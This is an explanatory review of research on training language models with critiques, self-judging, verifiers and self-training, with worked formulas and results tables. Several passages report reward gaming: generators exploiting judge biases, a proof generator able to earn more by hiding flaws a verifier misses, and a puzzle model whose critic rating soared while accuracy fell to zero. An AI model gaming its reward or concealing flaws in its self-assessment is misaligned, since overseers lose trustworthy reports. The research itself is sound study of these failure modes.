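Every successful correction starts with a wrong answer, so a model trained only on them cannot learn when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples where both attempts were right fixed this problem, but the model then corrected fewer errors. Kumar and colleagues use the term *behaviour collapse* for this result, in which the model gives the best first answer it can and hardly changes it.

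Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with correct ones created a second problem. The model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting the answers it gave after training, because training had changed its mistakes and the examples covered only the earlier mistakes.

Reinforcement learning solves the second problem, because the model practises on its current answers. It does not by itself prevent collapse, since a model can earn full reward in training by getting the first answer right and repeating it. SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model for moving its first attempts away from those of the original model. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

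bonus = α × (second reward − first reward),

where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With α = 2, correcting a wrong answer earns 3 in total and being right twice earns 2. Being wrong twice earns nothing, and spoiling a right answer costs 1. This could in principle encourage the model to get its first answer wrong on purpose, but first-attempt accuracy rose by more than seven points. Without the bonus, the gain from the first attempt to the second fell from 4.4 points to 2.6.

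After training, the model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers and made about 2% of its right ones wrong. Given its first-attempt accuracy, revision would have produced no net gain if it had made about 10% of the right answers wrong. After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 52.4% on its first attempt at HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 64.6% on its second. Both results required correct answers or program tests during training, but not afterwards.

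SCoRe makes revision worthwhile, but the user still has to have the model generate a second answer to get the benefit. Training on single attempts got 61.8% of first answers right, slightly more than SCoRe did. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found a similar limit when a judge wrote feedback between the attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts improved the second but barely changed the first.

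To fix this, Song and colleagues train the model to give the revised answer straight away, without the feedback. A common method called GRPO scores each answer by its reward minus the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. If feedback makes every revision correct, every reward equals the average, so all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of those were right, each correct revision scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Correct revisions score zero only when all the first attempts were right too.

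### Learning from a weaker critic

A model can also learn from how a critique changes its predictions, without training on a revised answer. In *self-distillation*, one copy of a model, the teacher, sees extra information such as a critique, and another copy, the student, learns to make the same predictions without seeing that information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2022 and reports that the method works substantially better when the student trains on its own text than on the teacher's.

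Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, use self-distillation to combine weak supervision with critique. Their weak supervisor provides no labels and never chooses between answers. It only has to point the strong model in a useful direction, for example by noting that a condition is missing or that a boundary case needs checking. The method, on-policy critique distillation, works as follows:

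1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model reads the question and one of the answers, and writes a critique.
3. The strong model revises the answer using the critique. The researchers keep the critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check rates the critique as relevant and useful.
4. A frozen copy of the strong model reads the question and the critique. It then goes through the original answer and gives its probabilities for the next token at each point.
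5. The trainable copy does the same without the critique, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the frozen copy.
6. The updated model writes new answers, the weak model criticises them, and the process repeats. The critic itself stays fixed.

The revised answer serves only to test the critique. Let x be the question, y the original answer and f the critique. For each example that passes, the loss is the sum over the tokens of y of

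KL( P(next token | x, answer so far) ‖ P_frozen(next token | x, f, answer so far) ),

where the KL divergence sums over all the possible tokens, not just two answers. Suppose the answer has reached a point where the trainable copy gives 90% to "therefore" and 10% to "however". The frozen copy has read that a condition is missing, and gives 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If training moves the first copy to 70% and 30%, it falls to about 0.02.

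A critique of a few sentences produces a target at every token, whereas a weak label gives one target for the whole answer. The targets all come from the strong model's own predictions, so the student has no weak answers to imitate. The critic can still mislead the student by changing what the frozen copy predicts.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For IFEval, they first fine-tuned the critic on 2,500 example responses, then trained the strong model on 2,500 other prompts. For GPQA, they trained on 129 questions and tested on another 121. The table gives average accuracy over eight answers per question.

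| Task | Strong model | Weak critic | Before training | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Phi-4-14B | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 61.6% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| GPQA | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 38.2% | 42.7% | 39.3% |

The IFEval gain looks real, since it lasted to the end of training. The GPQA gain is much less certain. It amounts to about five of 121 questions at the best of ten checkpoints, and the researchers picked that checkpoint using the same 121 questions. Most of the gain had disappeared by the last checkpoint. This kind of decline may be a wider problem, as *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) warns that self-distillation from feedback can degrade late in training.

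These training experiments used only the untrained strong model as a baseline, so they do not show whether critiques from a weak model work better than its labels or the strong model's own critiques. The supervision was also not purely weak, because filtering requires checking whether the revised answer is correct. A developer who can check that could use ordinary reinforcement learning, and Jin and colleagues did not test whether weak critiques add anything to it. The filter also does not compare the revision with the original answer, so a critique of an answer that was already right can pass.

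### What a misleading critique does

Before training, Jin and colleagues tested how much the quality of a critique matters. They had Phi-4-14B answer each question several times and revise each answer using a critique from Phi-4-mini. In further tests, they used a single critique for all the answers to a question. The "best" critique had turned a wrong answer into a right one, if any had done so, and the "worst" had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The figures show how often at least one of four final answers was correct. GPQA Diamond is a harder subset of GPQA.

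| Critique | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 72.3% |
| A separate critique for each answer | 77.3% | 84.6% |
| Best critique, used for all four | 80.3% | 86.0% |
| Random critique, used for all four | 72.2% | 83.0% |
| Worst critique, used for all four | 68.2% | 81.6% |

On the science questions, a misleading critique gave clearly worse results than no critique, and a random one gave slightly worse results, perhaps partly because sharing a critique makes the four answers more alike. On IFEval, even the worst critique scored nine points higher than no critique. Much of that gain presumably came from having a second try at the instructions, regardless of the critique's content. Having Phi-4-14B revise its answers without any critique would have shown whether this was the case.

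The comparison also gives the revised answers more computation, since each takes two calls to the strong model. Four revised answers should therefore be compared with eight unrevised ones, which take the same number of calls to that model. On IFEval, the four revised answers still did much better, at 84.6% against 75.5%, but on GPQA Diamond they did worse, at 77.3% against 81.3%. They also did slightly worse on the AIME mathematics competition, at 81.7% against 83.3%, when Qwen3-8B was paired with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic.

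If a misleading critique got through the filter, the frozen copy would shift its probabilities towards the mistake at many points in the answer, and the student would learn to do the same without seeing a critique. The filter catches such critiques when the revised answer is visibly wrong, but it offers much less protection on tasks where nobody can mark the answers.

### Where in an answer the critique helps

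The form of a critique affects what self-distillation teaches. For each token that the student wrote, the training signal is

log(probability with the critique) − log(probability without it).

If a critique lowers a token's probability from 40% to 20%, the signal is log(0.5), or about −0.7, and the student becomes less likely to write that token. Ideally the signal would be strongly negative at the mistake and positive elsewhere.

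Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared giving a teacher a full reference solution with giving it a step-by-step critique that copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. The reference solution made the signal negative almost everywhere, even when the student's answer was right, because it was worded differently and solved the problem differently. The critique concentrated the negative signal around the error. Critiques that called a step correct without copying it also lowered the probability of good tokens.

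Average accuracy on mathematics problems was 35.8% with these critiques, 30.6% with reference solutions and 19.7% with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and the critic was a much larger model that could see the reference solution. The vague hints that Jin and colleagues accept from a weak critic would probably give a less focused signal.

Another difficulty is that the teacher has to predict the rest of an answer that has already gone wrong. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured this with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. On problems that the teacher could usually solve, its accuracy was 82% when it started from scratch but 29% when it continued from late in one of the student's wrong answers. Half of the failures in these late continuations ended in the same wrong answer as the student's. The teacher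 was more reliable at finding errors in the student's text. About three-quarters of the errors it listed were real, regardless of how badly it did at continuing.

The method in that paper, CriticOPD, therefore has the student use the critique to rewrite its answer from the last error onwards. The teacher, which also sees the critique, scores only the rewritten part, and the student learns to produce that part without seeing the critique. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 54.7%, compared with 50.1% for ordinary distillation from the same teacher. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points when the student and teacher were given the correct answer but no critique, probably because the student learned to state answers without deriving them. It fell by only 1.5 points when a generic comment replaced both the critique and the answer, so much of the benefit came from rewriting after the error.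 CriticOPD relies on a stronger teacher and on correct answers, so its results are evidence about how to use critiques, not about weak supervision.

### Refinements from a weaker model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, add critiques to GRPO. When all of a model's answers to a training question are wrong, their method, Critique-GRPO, has the model revise them using critiques. The model then trains on the best revisions along with its original answers, with extra weight on correct steps that it would have been unlikely to write. This lets the model learn from questions where every answer would otherwise earn the same reward of zero.

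Revisions succeeded far more often when the critiques were detailed. Given step-by-step critiques, a 7-billion-parameter model corrected its answers to 55% of the questions it still failed after reinforcement learning. When told only that its answer was wrong, it corrected 7%, and adding the correct answer brought no improvement. Across eight sets of reasoning problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.2% before training, 63.8% after GRPO and 68.3% after Critique-GRPO with step-by-step critiques. With critiques that it wrote itself, it averaged 68.1%.

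In a test of weak-to-strong generalisation, the weaker Qwen3-8B-Base wrote the revisions used to train Qwen3-8B. The student scored 65.6%, 1.8 points more than with GRPO. But the critiques contained the correct answers, so the weaker model only had to write solutions that led to them. The student scored slightly higher, 66.3%, when it wrote the revisions itself from the same kind of critique. About 1.25 of the 1.8 points gained over GRPO came from AIME 2024, where the student solved three more of the 30 problems. It did slightly worse than with GRPO on three of the other four mathematics sets.

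The method may not be easy to reproduce in other settings. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* reports that Critique-GRPO left two small Qwen3 models about two points less accurate than before training. That paper promotes a competing method and used smaller models that did not reason at length before answering, so its result does not refute the original one.

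### Rescues and regressions in coding agents

Coding agents are a harder test for a critic because it has to judge unfinished work. In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a critic that monitors an agent as it works and sends it notes. Each note contains one problem, a suggested correction and a way to tell when the problem is solved. They tested four agents of different strengths, mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic.

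They also used the notes to train a 9-billion-parameter agent, Qwen3.5-9B, with the larger Qwen3.8-27B as its critic. They kept only the runs in which the agent completed its task, and rewrote each note in place as the agent's own reasoning. After fine-tuning on these runs, the agent worked without a critic and completed 38.9% of tasks from unfamiliar software projects, up from 28.7%. Training on the larger model's own runs worked equally well on those tasks (39.5%), but reduced the agent's score on Terminal-Bench, a different set of tasks, from 23.6% to 7.9%. The agent trained on its own corrected runs scored 25.8% on Terminal-Bench. Mei and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the actions, arguing that imitating another model's behaviour shifts the agent further from what it could already do.

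While the critic was in use, its notes had mixed effects. Mei and colleagues counted a *rescue* when an agent completed a task it had never completed alone, and a *regression* when it failed one it had always completed alone. All four agents gained overall on the tasks where they received notes, but the stronger agents had more rescues and more regressions. Some of each would happen by chance, because an agent that succeeds in a few runs may fail in the next. The stronger agents probably had more of both because they act on notes more readily, including notes they would do better to ignore.

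A second check on each note before it reached the agent reduced the damage. Another call to the critic's model tested whether the evidence supported the note, and a similar check decided when the problem was solved. The critic raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on Terminal-Bench by 7.9 points with these checks and by 2.6 without them.

These results give mixed support for using weak critics. A strong student can make good use of a brief hint, but that responsiveness also makes a wrong hint more harmful. Mei and colleagues' main critic was also a capable model. A weaker one would probably send more mistaken notes and check them less reliably.

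## Training the critic and the generator together

Jin and colleagues kept their weak critic fixed while the strong model learned from it. A critic can also learn during training, and in some systems it is the same model as the generator. Its supervision might then improve along with the answers, but it can also learn from its own mistaken judgements. The outcome depends heavily on whether the critic's judgements are checked against human labels, checked by a program, or not checked against anything outside the training loop.

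### Models that reward their own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B both write answers and score them. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 good answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A model wrote the example scores, and the researchers kept only those that put answers in the same order as human raters had. Each round of the loop then worked as follows:

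1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts, and the model in training answers each one four times.
2. The model in training scores every answer out of five for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The researchers average three scores per answer.
3. The best and worst answers to a prompt form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
4. The model trains on these pairs, and the updated model starts the next round.

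The training method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula from RLHF but replaces the reward model's score r with

β log(p / p₀),

where p is the probability that the model now gives to the whole answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this round, and β is a constant. Suppose β is 0.1, the log-probability of the better answer has risen by 10 and that of the worse one has fallen by 10. The better answer then leads by two points, which the formula turns into an 88% chance of being preferred. Training pushes this figure up for every pair.

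With GPT-4 as the judge, the model won 9.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo before the first round, 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. Part of this gain may come from length, since the average answer more than doubled in length and judges tend to favour longer answers. Gains in mathematics and logical reasoning were small, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps.

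The model also became a slightly better judge. It agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs before it saw any scoring examples and on 78.7% afterwards. Two rounds of self-rewarding raised this to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the human rankings at the start. After that, the loop trained the model only to write answers, and nothing outside the model corrected its judgement. Yuan and colleagues suggest that its judging improved as a side effect of following instructions better.

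### Judging the judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) treats the lack of training in judging as the main limit on this loop. If the generator improves and the judge does not, the judge eventually cannot distinguish the generator's best answers from its good ones. Training then stalls, or the generator learns to exploit the judge's biases.

The remedy is to give the same model a third role, the *meta-judge*. The model writes seven answers to a prompt and judges each of them 11 times. The researchers pick the answer whose scores vary most, and the meta-judge compares its judgements two at a time to decide which applies the scoring rules more accurately. The researchers turn these comparisons into a ranking using ratings like those in chess. The best and worst judgements form a DPO pair, so the model learns to judge by the same method it learns to answer. To stop answers from growing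 longer, the researchers pair the shortest answer scoring near the top, as the winner, with the longest scoring near the bottom, as the loser.

After four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge added about four of the 16.5 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, training with the meta-judge scored 29.1% and self-rewarding scored 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

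The evidence that the judge itself improved is weaker. On 170 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked, the original model agreed with GPT-4 56% of the time and the final one 57%. Agreement rose more, from 56% to 64.5%, when each model picked the best and worst of seven answers and GPT-4 then compared the two. But self-rewarding alone reached 64.4% on that test.

The meta-judge also developed a strong bias towards higher scores. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time before training and 98% after one round. The judge learned from these preferences, and its average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of five, leaving little room to separate good answers from very good ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. As with self-rewarding, human rankings shaped the judge at the start and nothing external corrected it later.

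### Verifying proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used far more expert labour to keep the judge accurate. Their model writes mathematical proofs and checks them. A program that compares final answers is little help here, because a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning and many theorems have no numerical answer.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof earned 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps earned 0.5, and a fatally flawed one earned 0. The verifier learned to read a proof without a reference solution, describe any faults and give a score. As long as it followed the required format, its reward was

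1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

This formula rewards the verifier for a correct score, whatever reasons it gives. A verifier could correctly give a flawed proof 0 while describing a fault that does not exist, and a generator that tried to fix that fault would not improve the proof. Shao and colleagues therefore added a second check, *meta-verification*. Experts rated some of the verifier's analyses on whether the faults were real and justified the score, and the researchers trained another model to predict these ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating, so a correct score supported only by invented faults would earn little or no reward.

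The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The model that supplied part of the reward also measured this improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to produce analyses which that model scores highly. Still, that model had been trained by experts to recognise real faults, whereas the meta-judge in the Meta-Rewarding experiments relied only on its own judgements.

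#### Rewarding honest self-assessment

When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to prove a theorem and assess its own proof, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it on both parts of the task. The generator writes a proof, followed by an analysis and a score for that proof, and its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its analysis.

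The verifier supplies the proof score. Accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the two scores, and meta-verification supplies the quality rating. With a quality rating of 1, the rewards are as follows:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the verifier has found a fault, the generator always gets a higher reward for admitting it than for hiding it, and a still higher one for repairing it. The reward counts a self-assessment as honest if it agrees with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof 1, a generator that reports the flaw and scores itself 0 gets a reward of 0.76, while one that says nothing can get 1.

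#### Where the human labels stopped

As the generator improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, so the verifier needs new and harder examples. At first, people labelled them with the help of faults that the verifier had suggested. The researchers later automated the process:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, several rounds of meta-verification check it, and the majority decides whether it is real.
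3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

This works because many analyses find more flaws than one does. If a single analysis has a 10% chance of noticing a given flaw, 40 independent analyses have a 98.5% chance of noticing it at least once. Repeated analyses by one model are not fully independent, though. If the verifier cannot recognise a certain kind of flaw, the process labels a proof with that flaw as sound and trains the next verifier on that label.

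The verifier therefore depended on human labels for accuracy in the early rounds. In the last two rounds, the automated process replaced human annotation entirely, but quality checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

#### Contest results

On the hardest problems, the finished model kept a pool of 64 candidate proofs and analysed each 64 times. It rewrote the best ones to address the faults it had found, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90.

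Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 analyses. On the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own work, which suggests that training it to assess itself succeeded. Because experts did the marking, these results are much stronger evidence than a rise in the verifier's own scores. But they do not show how much of the success came from the training loop, because the search also used a great deal of computation on each problem.

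### Kimi K2's critic and its rubrics

Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, but there is no such standard for a good story or research report. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model, released in 2025, both on tasks with checkable results and on tasks without them. When results couldn't be checked, K2 acted as its own critic. It first learned to judge from collections of human preferences and similar data. During reinforcement learning, it then compared its own answers in pairs using *rubrics*, or written lists of criteria. Some rubrics describe general qualities an assistant should have, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request.

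K2 also works on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the result. The developers keep updating the critic on these attempts, so it continues to receive reliable labels for the current generator's work. The checks directly correct the critic's judgements on these problems, but they can only indirectly improve its judgements on tasks that a program can't check. A critic that gets better at spotting contradictions in a proof plausibly also gets better at spotting them in a report, but it is much less obvious that it would get better at spotting a dull story.

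Rubrics can fall behind the generator too. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a model reads reports of an agent's failed and successful runs and proposes new criteria. It prioritises failures that no existing criterion caught, and it sharpens criteria that apply to nearly every run, since these cannot separate good runs from bad ones. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes other methods from 2026 that train the rubric-writing model together with the generator or the judge.

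### Why a frozen critic goes stale

A generator's mistakes can change as it trains, so a critic that has learned to correct the early ones may be of little help with later ones. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, looked for this change in agents that shop online, do household tasks in a text-based simulation, run simulated science experiments and search for answers to questions. They collected failed runs from early, middle and late in training and had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure. The typical causes shifted during training, although some errors persisted in the household and science tasks.

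Their method, ECHO, trains the critic alongside the agent. The agent attempts a task and gets a score, s, between 0 and 1. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques. The agent then tries again with each critique in turn, and a critique that leads to a new score of s′ earns

log((1 − s + 0.1) / (1 − s′ + 0.1)).

An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 gives a reward of about 0.05, but one from 0.90 to 0.95 gives 0.29. The critic is therefore still rewarded for finding small faults once the agent is nearly perfect.

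Li and colleagues compared ECHO with a version that never updated the critic and with ordinary reinforcement learning without one. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the scores out of 100 were as follows:

| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Critic trained alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
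| Searching for answers | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

On the science tasks, the frozen critic was much worse than no critic, and a 7-billion-parameter model showed nearly the same drop. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents followed advice that no longer applied. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of outdated advice, because a critic frozen from the start has presumably also never been trained to give useful feedback. The shopping task provides better evidence, because the agent with the frozen critic did well early in training, then improved more slowly and fell behind.

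ECHO grounds its critic in the score from the task environment, such as whether the agent completed the household task. Li and colleagues warn that if this score is flawed, both the critic and the agent may learn to exploit the flaw.

The damage can be worse when a frozen critic supplies the reward itself. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes such a case in a puzzle-solving model. The critic's rating of the model's answers rose from about 3 to over 80, while the share of correct answers fell from 78% to 0%. To prevent this, the critic had to keep learning from the model's current answers, and giving it more training beforehand was not enough.

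Updating the critic does not solve the problem if the critic also produces the new labels. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) trained an image generator for five rounds and updated its verifier between rounds on the verifier's own labels. Each update briefly improved the verifier's agreement with an outside panel, but agreement then declined again. The peak correlation fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last.

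Labels that come from running the code avoid this circularity. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics on about 28,000 examples with known outcomes to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve its results. Their 9-billion-parameter critic correctly predicted whether a change would help, harm or make no difference 60.7% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

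On four tasks, they also kept updating two critics during the search for a better program, using the results of each program they ran. Updating by self-distillation led to a better final program than a frozen critic in all eight comparisons, though often only slightly. Updating by GRPO did so in only four of the eight. Accurate labels alone were evidently not enough, perhaps because each search ran only about 30 programs.

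Running every program uses a lot of resources, so the researchers also used the critic to reward a model for proposing good changes, and ran the code only when the critic was uncertain. This allowed 2.75 times as many training updates for the same number of program runs. However, when the critic is confident but wrong, the code isn't run, so nothing corrects the mistake.

### Scoring a critique by the revision it produces

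ECHO gives a critique credit for any improvement on the agent's second try, even if the agent ignored the advice. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tried to assign credit more precisely on creative writing and research reports.

The first experiments tested what makes a critique useful. Replacing a small critic with a larger one led a judge to rate the critiques more highly, but the same generator's revisions hardly improved. When a larger generator received the same critiques, its revisions improved considerably. The usefulness of a critique therefore depends on whether the particular generator can act on it.

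Their reward, TAISCORE, comes from another model, gpt-oss-120B, which reads the request, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the revision follows the advice, whether that aspect of the answer improved, and whether everything still fits the request. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10.

The critic writes four critiques of the same answer, and the generator revises the answer once for each. GRPO turns the four scores into *group-relative advantages*:

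advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If the four critiques score 9, 3, 3 and 1, the mean is 4 and the population standard deviation is 3. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. Training makes the critic more likely to write the first critique and less likely to write the others, especially the last. All four critiques concern the same answer and go to the same generator, so an easy prompt or a strong generator cannot make one look better than the rest.

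Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale. Scores of 4.5, 3.9, 3.9 and 3.7 would give the same advantages as the scores above. This scaling lets the critic learn from small differences, but it also magnifies differences that are only noise in the judge's scores.

The generator learns from the same process. A judge that does not see the critique compares each revision with the first answer, and the generator trains by DPO on pairs where the revision was better. Kim and colleagues alternated between training the critic and training the generator for three rounds. They used 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for both and measured the generator's first answers on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks:

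| Critic behind the generator's training | Generator's score |
|---|---|
| None (generator before training) | 72.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, with no training as a critic | 75.4 |
| Trained on ratings of the critique alone | 75.2 |
| Trained on improvement in the answer alone | 75.6 |
| Trained with TAISCORE, then fixed | 76.0 |
| Trained with TAISCORE and updated each round | 76.7 |

The small trained critic did better than one with about 15 times as many parameters, but most of the gain came simply from training on revisions. TAISCORE was only slightly better than rewarding improvement alone, which is close to what ECHO does. Its lead was larger on one other writing test, where it scored 53.8 against 45.1. Updating the critic each round added 0.8 points on WritingBench.

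Kim and colleagues also ran a control that Jin and colleagues did not. Before training the generator, they found that revising an answer using a critique of that answer raised the score by 2.8 points, compared with 1.0 without a critique and 0.6 with a critique of a different answer. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore depended on the critique's comments on that particular answer.

No human labels or executable checks enter this loop, so the critic is only as reliable as gpt-oss-120B, the model that scores it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored a sample of the same revisions and chose the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts, but two language models can easily share biases. A small human test is more reassuring. Three people compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the generator trained with the updated critic on 36 prompts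 and the one trained with the fixed critic on five. That test covers only three rounds of training. Because gpt-oss-120B stays fixed while the critic and generator are updated, they could learn to exploit it over a longer run, as they would any other frozen critic.

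## When a model's own judgement can improve it

Without human labels, programs or an outside judge, a model can still train on the answers it rates highly, as self-rewarding models do. This works if the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure that advantage with the generation–verification gap, the gain in average quality from filtering or reweighting a model's answers by its own judgement.

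Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. When it checks its answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 54/66, or 81.8%, of those it accepts are right. The gap between this and the original 60% is 21.8 percentage points. Perfect checking would raise accuracy by 40 points, so the *relative gap* is 21.8/40, or about 0.55. The relative gap makes it easier to compare strong and weak models, since a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point.

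The model then trains on the accepted answers. If it learns to reproduce them faithfully, it will answer the question correctly 81.8% of the time without filtering.

### Why repeated rounds stop helping

Whether a second round helps depends on whether the model repeats its mistakes when it checks. Suppose it always gives the same verdict on a given answer. After the first round, it produces only answers that it accepts, and 18.2% of them are wrong. A second check removes none of these errors because the model accepts them all again, so the gap is now zero.

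If the model instead made independent mistakes each time it checked, every round would triple the odds that an accepted answer is right, because the model accepts right answers three times as often as wrong ones. Accuracy would reach 93.1% after the second round and 97.6% after the third.

Real models behave more like the case with fixed verdicts. Song and colleagues ran several rounds on school mathematics problems with Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models stopped improving about as quickly as smaller ones. In the first round, the accuracy of the two smallest models rose by more than the gap, but only because fine-tuning taught them to put their answers in the required format.

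The models' answers also became less varied. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model was more likely to produce a correct answer within a few attempts, but less likely to produce one within many. Song and colleagues suggest that the model could not recognise some rare correct answers, and so came to give wrong ones instead.

Combining different kinds of check can catch more errors. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, two kinds of check gave gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points when used separately. Keeping only the answers that passed both gave a gap of 7.7 points.

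### Which models and tasks have a gap

The smallest models had no positive gap on two sets of mathematics problems under nearly every method of checking, although they solved some of the problems. When models reasoned before scoring an answer, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining.

Song and colleagues also had models check one another's answers. More capable verifiers widened the gap, and more capable generators, whose errors were harder to detect, narrowed it. When a smaller model checked a larger one, as in weak supervision, the gap was not reliably positive.

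The benefit also depends on the task. Only the largest models benefited from checking their answers to 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, even though checking a completed sudoku should be much easier than solving one. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this to 25.8%, while the smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing. On trivia questions, even Qwen2-72B gained less than one point from filtering. Song and colleagues argue that a model needs the same knowledge to recognise a correct fact as to produce it.

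### Sharpening

Self-training adds no outside information, so any improvement has to come from what the model already contains. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe the process as *sharpening*, in which training concentrates probability on the answers that the model already rates highly. The rating can be a score the model writes, but their main analysis uses the probability the model gives to the whole answer.

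A model can miss its most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it starts a proof by induction 60% of the time and by contradiction 40% of the time. Its inductive proofs are split evenly between two versions, so each has a probability of 30%. When it starts by contradiction, it writes the same proof 90% of the time, which gives that proof a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely option at each step produces a proof by induction, although the most likely complete proof is the one by contradiction.

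One way to sharpen a model is to sample many answers to each question, keep the one it rates highest and fine-tune on the results. Another is reinforcement learning with the model's own rating as the reward and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. If the rating is the logarithm of the answer's original probability p, the ideal result is proportional to

p^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 0.5, this cubes each probability before rescaling them to add up to 1. Three answers that start at 50%, 30% and 20% end at 78%, 17% and 5%. The model improves considerably if the first answer is right, but if the second is right, it now gives the right answer little more than half as often as before.

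Sharpening therefore helps only where a model's confidence tracks correctness. Huang and colleagues found some evidence that it often does. Phi-3.5-Mini tended to assign higher probabilities to its correct solutions to competition mathematics problems than to its incorrect ones. Across seven models and six tasks, picking the most likely of 50 sampled answers often worked better than choosing the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning some of the models on answers picked this way also improved them.

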